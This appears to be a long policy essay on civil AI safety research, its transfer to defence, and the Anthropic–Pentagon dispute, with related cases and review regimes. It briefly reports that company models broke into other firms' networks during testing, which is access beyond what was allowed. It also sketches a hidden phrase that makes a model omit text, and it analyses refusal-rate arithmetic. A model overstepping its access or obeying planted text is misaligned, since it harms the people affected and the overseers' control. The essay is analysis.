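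Advocates of transfer can reply that the model leaves out what the army would have done instead. Some of the 900 extra uses may replace attacks by artillery or piloted aircraft, which also hit the wrong people. Suppose those older methods have an error rate of 3 per cent. If all 900 extra uses replace older attacks, wrongful strikes fall from 32 (27 with the older methods and five with the unimproved system) to ten. If none of them does, wrongful strikes rise from five to ten. The improved system results in fewer wrongful strikes if more than about 167 of the 900 extra uses, or just under one in five, replace older attacks.

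Greater reliability can also reduce the number of weapons an army fires. If half its drones hit their targets, it needs an average of two per target, but if nine in ten do, it needs about 1.1, or 44 per cent fewer. A commander with drones to spare may, however, add targets that weren't worth attacking before.

American policy gives some reason to expect wider use of military AI. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee behind the new testing criteria also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The White House memorandum orders both faster adoption and better assurance. Neither document shows that better assurance causes wider use, since both could follow from a decision to rely more on AI. The number of weapons an army fields also depends on money, factories and the course of a war. An army that has approved a drone but can afford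 only 300 will stay below the break-even point of 500.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats every strike that hits its intended target as harmless. To include unjust orders, let q be the share of orders that nobody should have given. A wrongful strike now happens either because the system errs or because it correctly carries out a bad order, so the expected number is

H = N × (e + q(1 − e))

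If one order in ten is unjust, the original system, at 100 uses a year, causes 100 × (0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or 14.5, wrongful strikes. The improved system causes 109 at 1,000 uses, and its break-even point falls from 500 uses to 133. Reliability research can reduce the error rate, e, but not the share of unjust orders, q. As that share rises, a smaller increase in use is enough to cancel the benefit.

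People often point out, correctly, that a reliable truck or radio also helps a bad army, and few people want engineers to build unreliable trucks to prevent that. Unreliable weapons also do harm, because their misses can hit people who weren't the target. But a soldier can refuse or report an unjust order, and a weapon that replaces the soldier removes that check. Better records might restore part of it. The Senate draft would require systems to keep data on how they selected each target. If someone is willing to investigate, that data could help prove that an order was unlawful.

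Who uses a system therefore matters as much as its error rate, and the developer often can't control who uses it. The maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which the maker disputes. A published safety method is even harder to control than a drone, because any state can download it, whether it is defending itself or attacking a neighbour.

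Deterrence could raise or lower the number of uses. A country whose defences work reliably may face fewer attacks and fire fewer weapons, but a government that expects a quick and precise war may be more willing to start one. The model can't show which effect is larger, because the number of uses is one of its inputs.

It also counts every wrongful strike equally, though one may destroy an empty shed and another may kill a hundred people. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a border patrol system that misreads warning shots and returns fire, which could start a war. For defensive systems, more use may instead reduce harm, as long as they rarely hit the wrong target. A ship's supervised gun, for example, saves lives each time it shoots down an incoming missile.

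Finally, the model treats the whole change as an effect of the research, but most projects only make a method available sooner. In the example, the improvement raises wrongful strikes by five a year. If a defence contractor would have developed the same method six months later, the civil project adds about 2.5 wrongful strikes in total. Where the improvement saves lives, the project likewise accounts for only six months of the benefit.

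### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability was one issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. By February 2026, American national security agencies were using Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The contracts had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow both. Anthropic complained that new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing these uses (Fortune, 2026). Amodei refused the demand on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

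Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He raised oversight as a separate concern, because such weapons can't exercise the judgement of trained troops and need guardrails that do not yet exist.

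In the same statement, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make these systems more reliable, but wrote that the department had not accepted. After the government penalised the company, he again gave reliability as the first of his two reasons, according to TechCentral.ie.

The offer clearly illustrates the mechanism that critics of transfer describe. Anthropic gave unreliability as a reason to keep its models out of a class of weapons, then proposed research that would remove this reason if it succeeded. The objection about oversight would have remained. An advocate of transfer would call the offer responsible, since the Pentagon might otherwise build such weapons with another supplier's less reliable model.

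The Pentagon's behaviour fits less well with the idea that armed forces wait for assurance. It demanded permission for a use of Claude that Anthropic considered unsafe and, by Anthropic's account, did not take up the company's offer of help. But even with that permission in a contract, an offensive autonomous weapon built around Claude would still have needed both rounds of senior approval before entering service, unless the deputy secretary waived them. The Pentagon may also have preferred to get its reliability research elsewhere, as it does when DARPA pays weapons companies through SABER.

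The White House has since made it riskier for suppliers to set limits. Its June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to one year. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, explain that this covers companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. They add that many consider the rule a response to the dispute with Anthropic. In terms of the harm model, the government wants suppliers to lower the error rate but not to restrict the number or kind of uses.

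NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon had until early September 2026 to make the changes to Directive 3000.09 that the memorandum ordered. Loosening the directive would make fielding a weapon depend less on assurance, while tightening it would make assurance more valuable to anyone who wants to field one.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two days after Amodei's statement, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. That day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. Bloomberg's investigation found that at least 123 children were among the dead.

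The Pentagon has been slow to explain the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that lawmakers pressed the Pentagon in July to release the findings. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

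The public therefore knows about the cause mainly from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises their account. The officials named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline mentions only AI, although it was one of several causes.

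Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for finding and managing targets, had recommended the school site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Neither statement shows how much the software contributed, or whether the people who approved the strike would have chosen the same site without it.

If the reported account is right, the software could have worked as designed. A program that draws on old records will recommend a site listed in them as military, and tests of its robustness to noise or camouflage would not reveal that a school now stood there. In safety engineering terms, the system could have passed verification but failed validation. The strike might not even count as an unintended engagement under the Pentagon's definition, because the commanders may have meant to hit that site and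 been wrong about what it was.

Some civil safety methods address this kind of failure. A run-time monitor could withhold any recommendation based on an image more than 30 days old, or compare each site with a current map of schools and hospitals. Such checks are neither new nor difficult. The armed forces would hardly have needed a civil research programme to build them, but they would have needed the will to do so and enough staff to deal with the alerts.

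The reported staff cuts and reliance on AI suggest another reason why a more reliable system may not do less harm. Suppose a targeting system proposes a wrong site 2 per cent of the time and human reviewers miss one in ten of those errors. The combined error rate is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2 per cent. Engineers then halve the system's error rate to 1 per cent, but the reviewers, now fewer and more trusting, miss half of the errors. The combined rate rises to 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent, two and a half times as high as before.

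Critics of transfer can't use Minab to show that assurance led to more use, because none of these reports suggests that commanders relied on Maven because of test results. But the case shows how AI could increase use without assurance. Erfan says the system does work that used to take human analysts hours. A staff that needs less time for each target can approve more in a day, and may check each one less.

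The case doesn't support advocates either, because one strike can't show whether planners make more mistakes with AI than without it. In 1999, long before anyone used Maven, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed outdated maps. A fair comparison would need the number of strikes and errors under each method. The Senate draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in autonomous weapons and military AI. If researchers also had a count of uses, they could begin to replace the invented figures in the harm model with real ones.

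### Nuclear safety between rivals

Governments faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American engineers developed coded locks, known as permissive action links, which stop anyone without the code from detonating a weapon. American officials let the Soviet Union learn of the idea, which made Soviet weapons safer to keep. They considered this a benefit because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too.

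The comparison supports sharing safety methods with militaries, up to a point. If two opposing armies use AI systems that might misread a warning shot, each benefits when the other's system makes fewer mistakes. An engineer who accepts this as a reason to share a method with a rival could hardly cite safer weapons as a reason to withhold it from an ally or their own country.

Nuclear planners want a weapon that always works when they order its use and never works otherwise. A coded lock on a nuclear weapon helps only with the second goal. Many AI safety methods help with both, because a target recogniser that withstands camouflage also hits more of its intended targets. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a lock could reduce the risk of accidents without much danger that authorised use would grow tenfold. Armed forces already use drones every day, and greater reliability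 makes those drones more useful to them.

Researchers who want to reduce accidents without encouraging attacks could therefore concentrate on functions that stop a weapon, such as an abort command, a limit on the area of an attack, and a monitor that prevents firing when a scene looks unfamiliar. Even these functions can increase the use of weapons. A government with good locks on its nuclear weapons may feel able to keep more of them ready to fire, and a commander may release drones near a town because they are supposed to stop at its edge. The effect is probably weaker than for a better recogniser, but nobody has measured it for AI weapons.

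In his 2024 article *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, Ding studied how countries share nuclear safety and security technology. He argues, as quoted by Asia Experts Forum, that scientists need close technical cooperation to build enough trust to pass on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily write down. The habits that keep a stock of weapons safe are therefore harder to pass on than the idea of a coded lock, which can spread through a speech.

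Knowledge in AI safety is similarly divided between published formulas and the experience engineers gain from using them. If Ding's argument applies to AI safety, a civil consortium may help its defence members more through years of shared work than through its publications. Researchers who wanted to prevent this would have to stop working with the contractor, since withholding a paper would make little difference.

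## What defence partners change in the research

Engineers who work together share habits as well as technical knowledge, so a contractor can influence a civil laboratory as much as it learns from one. The laboratory may start working on the contractor's research problems and adopt its secrecy and its view of acceptable risk. Some researchers would object to that even if none of their results were ever used in a weapon.

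### The choice of problems

A defence partner can help set a programme's agenda without making the programme military. The defence contractors in Confiance.ai helped choose its academic work, yet most of the published test cases were civil.

The Pentagon gained more direct influence in July 2025, when it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses such as warfare, intelligence and logistics. The Pentagon could give them test datasets for military tasks, along with briefings on missions and threats, to inform how they developed and released their technology. If a laboratory scores every new version of a model on a military dataset, its engineers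 will notice and fix any drop in that score, but they may miss a drop on a task that nobody scores, such as explaining a benefits form.

Universities may feel a similar pull. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expected governments to direct a growing share of their academic AI funding to topics with a military use. Suppose a university has 20 safety researchers, eight of whom study false medical advice from chatbots. A contractor pays for five more people to study camouflage, and three of the medical researchers join them because the data are better. The number of safety researchers rises from 20 to 25, but the number studying medical advice falls from eight to five.

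That might still be a good exchange, because defence partners bring things that civil laboratories lack. Civil teams that test robustness usually have to invent an attacker, whereas defence engineers have studied real ones. In DARPA's SABER programme, they must combine jamming, hacking and misleading images in a single attack. They also face demanding problems, such as working out how little data they need to safely retrain a recogniser that must cope with new camouflage by morning. The answer would help a hospital that has just replaced its scanner, too.

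Defence money is less clearly an advantage. OpenAI's contract ran for two years and Europe's AIDA project runs for three and a half, both shorter than the four years of the mainly civil CSIA, although people often describe defence funding as long-term. The contracts with the four AI companies also paid for military prototypes, not for safety research as such. A better reason to expect long-term support is that military aircraft stay in service for decades, so their makers need ways to monitor and update a model over that time. This matters less to a company that replaces its chatbot every few months.

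### Secrecy and the movement of researchers

The government released OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026 with the entire "System Oversight" section blacked out, so outsiders can't tell what oversight the two sides agreed on. According to The Intercept, the government also withheld descriptions of new work under the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

Secrecy does particular harm in safety research, where the most useful result is often the discovery of a way that a model fails. Suppose a military team discovers that a certain phrase in a document makes a language model leave out the next paragraph. Keeping this secret leaves hospitals that use the same model exposed, but publishing the phrase lets an enemy plant it in reports before the armed forces have repaired their systems. Software companies face the same choice over security flaws and often tell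 the supplier first, then publish after a delay, but an armed force that also wants to use the flaw against its enemies has a reason never to publish it.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a position paper at the 2025 NeurIPS AI conference, gives the fullest warning about research freedom. It argues that civil and military uses are unusually close in AI, which tempts governments to control who may publish, travel or collaborate. Officials who are unsure how much a result matters to national security may restrict it as a precaution. The paper's example is a university laboratory that comes under military classification rules and can no longer publish freely or work with foreign colleagues. It also mentions a proposal from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to place military AI research centres inside universities.

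Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that by 2024 the United States had imposed visa bans on some Chinese researchers. They consider such measures futile because AI expertise and code have already spread around the world, and they add that earlier restrictions backfired. Early in the Cold War, for example, the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who went on to found China's rocket programme.

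Refusing defence partners wouldn't remove the danger of secrecy. Governments restrict AI research because it has military value, and a paper on robust vision has that value whoever paid for it. A joint project's contract adds a second source of secrecy, but a university can negotiate its terms. Members of the European Parliament have raised similar worries about openness, and publication terms can address some of these worries.

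Defence involvement has also produced open research. DARPA's researchers on GARD put their tools in a public repository, and the Confiance.ai partners released their method under open licences. AI companies also keep plenty of secrets of their own. Outside scrutiny is probably hardest when corporate secrecy covers how a model works and military classification covers how soldiers use it, as *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* points out.

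### How engineers decide that something is safe enough

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute published that paper in April 2025. They mainly argue that AI laboratories have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering but dropped its thresholds. They call this "safety revisionism" and fear that it helps armed forces adopt systems that would fail an ordinary safety assessment.

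Their argument depends on the order in which safety engineers work. Take a boiler whose pressure rises too high once a year. A public authority first decides how often it will tolerate an explosion, say once in 5,000 years. The safety valve may then fail at most once in 5,000 operations, or 0.02 per cent. This falls within the third of four "safety integrity levels", which covers failure rates from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need 15,000 operations without a failure to show by testing alone that the valve meets the 0.02 per cent limit. Finally, the engineers write a safety case to show that this valve, in this boiler, meets that limit.

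For the first step, Khlaaf and West turn to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr recommended limiting each person's yearly risk of death from nuclear power to about one in 10,000, roughly the level people accept in everyday life. He also distinguished between measuring harm by its collective total and by its effect on each individual. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for one day each, but a society that values individuals will consider the first case worse. Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations give too much weight to the collective total, while democracies use both measures. In a democracy, he held, experts should only quantify the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide whether to accept it.

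Starr developed these ideas during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and he supported the atomic bombing of Japan. Khlaaf and West therefore see him as proof that a country can compete with a dangerous rival and still set strict limits on risk. They argue that AI companies use a supposed race with China to justify looser limits. No public authority has decided how much risk from AI is tolerable, so the companies have set their own limits.

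Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, uses a safety case to help set a robustness target, whereas in engineering the target is set first and the safety case shows that the system meets it. Other claims are about whether a model might "cause large-scale catastrophe", but don't define a catastrophe or specify a tolerable probability. Engineers therefore can't test these claims the way they can test a valve against a figure of 0.02 per cent.

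Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint about capability evaluations, which measure how well a model performs general tasks. A high score on puzzles is weak evidence that a model can help identify targets. Aviation authorities, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type, rather than certifying vehicles in general.

Khlaaf and West object that AI red-teaming differs from the exercise it is named after. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI red teams look for harmful outputs instead. Without a stated use, nobody can say which outputs would be hazardous or how rare they need to be. They think the proper equivalent would be boundary testing, in which engineers try inputs at the edges of a specification.

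Khlaaf and West find that the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, set up to develop a way of evaluating generative AI, also used capability evaluations instead of established defence methods. It ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Khlaaf and West also cite an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone. An engineer who asked how the estimate could go wrong in Gaza would probably find this error, which a general benchmark would not reveal.

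### Replies to the co-option argument

AI laboratories can answer that their evaluations serve a different purpose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how developers test whether a model is approaching a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. If it is, they guard the model's weights more closely and restrict its use. These tests can help a company decide whether to release a model, long before anyone knows how all its buyers will use it. The criticism applies fully only when a buyer treats the results as evidence that the model is dependable in a particular job, as Khlaaf and West believe the Pentagon did.

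*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) raises a related difficulty. On a broad view, AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Defining the field as a branch of safety engineering excludes some of that research, such as studies of whether future models might deceive their operators, because these don't concern a product that anyone has specified yet.

Events have also weakened part of Khlaaf and West's argument. They dismissed many concerns about what models might do by themselves as speculative. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing, a hazard that evaluations of hacking ability are designed to detect. Khlaaf, however, told The Intercept that the incidents cast doubt on whether these companies should help to build guardrails at all. She also sees a conflict of interest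 in the Pentagon contracts, under which the companies are to forecast the risks of their own products. One can accept both that capability evaluations are needed and that someone independent should carry them out.

The history supports Khlaaf and West's argument less than they suggest. Starr's figure applied to power stations, which governments build to serve the people living around them. A weapon is meant to kill, so an authority would need separate limits for soldiers, allied civilians and civilians on the other side. Khlaaf and West acknowledge that somebody has to decide "to whom safety is afforded". They also ask governments to preserve established military safety standards, while citing Starr's view that military organisations weigh risk badly. Someone could hold both positions by trusting military engineers more than military leaders, but Khlaaf and West don't argue for that.

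Another disagreement is over whether AI should be judged against average human performance. Khlaaf and West reject that threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Advocates of military AI often rely on the comparison when they say a system makes fewer mistakes than the artillery or analysts it replaces. A commander choosing between the two needs that comparison, but an average can hide a kind of failure that no person would commit.

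### Whether a defence partner raises the standard

If defence engineering is stricter than AI laboratory practice, a civil project might gain from partnering with a defence contractor. Khlaaf and West don't draw this conclusion, but their argument supports it. Engineers at Safran or Thales routinely state the intended use first, list the hazards and ask what failure rate the customer can tolerate.

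*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives some support to this idea. It finds that some work on AI safety cases uses the engineering literature in ways that assurance specialists might dispute, and calls for closer collaboration between AI safety researchers and these specialists. Defence contractors employ many of them, though so do railways and medical device makers. The paper also points to a limit on what defence can teach. Language models need both safety cases, which deal with accidents, and security cases, which deal with attackers. The two have historically been separate, particularly in defence, and specialists have had practical difficulties moving from one to the other.

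The answer also depends on which part of the defence sector is involved. *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the US defence secretary wants the Pentagon to adopt AI at "wartime speed". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document containing a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't include it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

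A low refusal rate shows that a model is obedient, but not that it is safe. Suppose a model refuses 5 per cent of requests, and one in five of those refusals is justified because the request is unlawful or rests on bad data. Cutting refusals to 1 per cent improves the model if the engineers remove only the mistaken ones. If they cut both kinds by the same proportion, the model will carry out eight in every 1,000 requests that it previously declined with good reason. A safety engineer would ask for separate rates of justified and mistaken refusals.

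Defence contractors may also have less financial reason to keep standards high. The legal publication Lawfare notes that civil companies have paid heavily for AI tools that failed their customers or broke the law, whereas taxpayers bear the cost of a failed military project. A contractor that also makes airliners or railway signals has more to lose, because civil regulators will examine its methods. On this evidence, a civil project is more likely to raise its standards by working with a contractor's certification engineers than by taking its requirements from the Pentagon.

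Khlaaf and West warn that civil authorities sometimes adopt military standards, so a loose military test for language models could later become the test for models used in policing or the power grid.

### What researchers agreed to

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing electricity through the grid more efficiently. At the time, Google still promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it had made in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven. Google dropped the promise in 2025 and announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026. Liguori stopped work the next day, took sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she also objected to Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military.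 She wrote to colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would benefit society on balance.

Alex Turner, who did alignment research at DeepMind, left too. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes trying to stop the Pentagon deal from inside the company. He lobbied senior managers, who insisted that Google wouldn't give in. He also proposed a framework, which he says was never evaluated. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that a Google director left over the military contracts in June, calling the decision "unavoidable". Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) carries a BBC report about several more objectors, some of whom had resigned from DeepMind.

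In December 2023, hundreds of people gathered outside Google's San Francisco offices to oppose its work for the Israeli government, according to In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. In 2018, foreign AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms maker. They called it off after the university promised not to develop autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control.

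These cases show that people who joined for civil work can object strongly when their employer takes on military work. We can't tell from them how many feel that way, because colleagues who approve, or who need the salary, rarely make the news. None of the Google staff left a joint safety project with a defence contractor. Turner's case comes closest because he worked on safety, but he objected to the company's deal rather than to a partner in his own research.

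A consortium can handle consent better than Google did. Confiance.ai was open about its defence members from the start, so a laboratory could decline to join. This helps a doctoral student less if their supervisor has already accepted, because the student may depend on the project for a salary and perhaps a visa. The NeurIPS paper recommends that universities protect students and young researchers from drifting into classified work, and let them take part only if they choose to.

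Employers can reasonably reply that nobody who publishes a method gets to approve every later use of it, that a company may change its business, and that some staff want to help defend their country and would resent a ban. But these points don't justify changing a researcher's project without telling them. OpenAI's February contract provides for company engineers to work alongside American forces, including at combatant commands. Filling those posts with volunteers would respect both the staff who want to do this work and those who don't.

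The NeurIPS paper raises a risk that few researchers are likely to have considered when they took civilian jobs. Under the first protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. It is unclear how this applies to shared models, data centres and laboratories, and the paper proposes settling the question through treaties or norms.

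### Objectors as regulators

Resignation leaves a company with fewer internal critics. The NeurIPS paper proposes instead that AI researchers help regulate military AI rather than avoid it. It argues that regulators need them because current rules leave technical questions open. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for a new review after a substantial change to a system but doesn't specify how much retraining counts as substantial.

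The paper suggests special oversight for any military system that meets two conditions. Machine learning must be necessary for the system to work and must bring risks of its own, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain. It must also contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if only by giving advice. A language model that ranks targets for a staff officer would probably qualify, although the Pentagon's directive doesn't cover it. Researchers would help an international forum write the tests, and each government would apply them with its own staff, so no government would have to reveal how its weapons work.

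*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further, proposing that AI researchers take a leading role in arms control research and draw on the experience of nuclear deterrence. Either plan would itself change which problems researchers choose. For instance, the NeurIPS paper recommends that regulators prioritise a system's performance in the field over its interpretability. If they did, laboratories that study how models work internally might find it harder to attract defence money.

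Both plans also require civil researchers to spend time with military officials, which some objectors would see as the first step towards working for them. The NeurIPS paper is a small piece of evidence against that fear, because one of its five authors, Paul Lushenko, worked at the US Army War College and still joined its call for universities to keep their civil research separate from defence.

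## Research review, civil clauses and licences

Researchers who want a say in the military use of their work could ask for a review before a project starts or before its results appear. The life sciences have the most developed review system, but it deals with dual use in the benefit-harm sense, where the worry is a stolen pathogen or a recipe for a new one. University civil clauses, licences, and contracts between research partners can address military use itself.

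### How biology reviews dangerous research

In 2004 the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, often called the Fink report, recommended reviewing seven kinds of "experiments of concern". These were experiments that would defeat a vaccine or make a pathogen resistant to drugs, more virulent, more transmissible, able to infect different species, harder to detect or usable as a weapon. Researchers would tick a box on a form they already sent to their institution's biosafety committee, and difficult cases would go to a national committee. The report's committee, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, wanted early review because scientists often share results informally long before they submit a paper. It left decisions about publication to scientists and journals.

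The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2012) combined a similar list of seven experiments with a list of 15 agents, such as the Ebola virus. If a project matched both lists, the funding agency asked whether someone could "directly" misapply the results to pose a significant threat. A 2014 policy gave research institutions a formal part in the screening because, according to the US health department (HHS), they know best what happens in their laboratories. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) covered many more agents and added a stricter review for work on potential pandemic pathogens.

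The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which required a replacement within 120 days. It also called for a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order also called for a strategy on research done without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered.

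The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July and was published eight days later, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy drops the list of agents but keeps seven dangerous outcomes. The government will not fund research intended to produce one of these outcomes, or research with a substantial risk of producing one, if the consequences for society could be serious. A new independent body will examine borderline projects, which remain suspended until the agencies have issued their guidance and set up the reviews. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that experts fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for an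 outbreak.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences leaves purely computational research largely unrestricted. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology but have not banned it from hazardous projects.

### An image-recognition paper under the same review

Suppose a university team wants to stop snowploughs from hitting parked cars. It writes a paper on recognising vehicles partly hidden by snow, mud or branches, using a training method that cuts the share of missed vehicles from 12 to 4 per cent. An army could use the same method to find camouflaged tanks.

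A biologist would first check the project against a list, but the vehicle team has no such list. If a government wrote one, an entry such as "recognition of partly hidden objects" would also cover software that looks for children behind parked cars. The seven experiments don't help either. The closest is helping a pathogen evade detection, and its counterpart in AI would be a pattern that hides a vehicle from a recogniser. The team's method defeats such patterns, so a biologist would probably compare it to a vaccine.

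The institution then screens the work. Under the 2026 policy, the lead scientist signs a statement on whether the work could be dangerous. If it could, a committee of at least five experts helps to weigh the risks and benefits. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that report no danger. The test in the 2024 policy was whether someone could misapply the results "with no, or only minor, modification". A contractor would have to retrain the vehicle recogniser on infrared pictures, which might take a few weeks. Nearly every paper on robustness needs a full review if the committee considers that change minor, and hardly any do otherwise.

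Germany's joint committee on security-relevant research also chose a narrow test. Its co-chair, Britta Siegmund, told Dreyer (*Militärforschung*, 2026) that the committee considers only knowledge, products or technologies that a third party could use directly to cause significant harm, and that few cases meet this test.

More basically, an air force that uses the method lawfully isn't misapplying it. The American policies list national security among the things that research should protect, so an American committee would probably treat use by its own country's army as a benefit and use by a hostile army as a harm. That distinction depends on who receives the technology, which governments regulate through export control.

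If the committee found a risk, it would need a plan to reduce it. Biologists can change the experiment, lock the laboratory and limit who handles the samples. The vehicle team has no samples to secure, and although it could keep its trained model private, a contractor would want to train its own. Changing the experiment would make the recogniser worse at recognising vehicles behind branches, so the snowploughs would hit more cars.

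The last decision concerns publication. The 2012 policy let agencies ask for voluntary cuts to a paper and, if other measures failed, classify the research or stop paying for it. In the vehicle paper, the description of how to train the model is both the dangerous part and the useful part, and without it nobody could check or use the paper's claim.

Review on the biological model suits some other AI safety work better. A red team's prompts that get a model to explain how to make a poison have an obvious misuse, and the team can withhold them while publishing the success rate. Reviewing projects early, as the Fink committee proposed, would also suit AI, since partners can still change the terms before work begins. Many German universities have ethics commissions that advise on security-relevant research, and these could discuss a defence partner without a list. However, Siegmund says responsibility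 rests with the lead scientists, many of whom may not know it.

### Civil clauses

A civil clause (*Zivilklausel*) commits a university to research for peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted the first one in Germany in 1986. Goessner (2025), a critic of military involvement in education, counts about 70 German institutions with such clauses.

Bremen's civil clause began as a voluntary commitment. Disputes over work with the arms industry continued, so the state wrote the rule into its higher education law in 2015, on a motion by the Green politician Henrike Müller. She is now the minister responsible for science and wants to abolish the clause. Böhm (2026), in *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*, reports that two opposition parties, the CDU and FDP, announced on 3 December 2026 that they would challenge it in court.

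In July, ntv's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* (2026) listed the University of Kassel among four universities in the state of Hesse with civil clauses. On 4 November, Kassel's senate voted for a new wording, according to dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026). The draft removed the explicit reference to civil purposes. In a student ballot, 82 per cent had voted to keep the old clause.

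Supporters of the change argued that nobody can clearly separate civil from military research any more. Stefan Stache, a union representative in the senate, replied that armies have always used civil goods and that what matters is the purpose of the research, which people can still identify. Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a statement by staff who campaigned for the clause, quotes him. Judging research by its purpose makes a clause workable but limits what it can do. The snowplough paper would pass because its purpose is civil, whatever an army did with it later.

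In *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, the campaign group Zivile Universität Kassel asked the senate to extend the university's civil clause to "transfer", meaning the university's exchanges with politics, business and civil society. The group also wanted an elected ethics commission whose decisions would bind the university. Without such a commission, applying the clause is left to the professors and managers who want the contract.

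Since August 2024, Bavarian law has, by contrast, prohibited universities from restricting research to civil uses, although Goessner says that no Bavarian university had a civil clause before then. The law also allows research results to be used for the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies. In the debate recorded in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Protokollauszug 26. Plenum* (2024), a speaker said that civil clauses are unconstitutional because they limit academic freedom.

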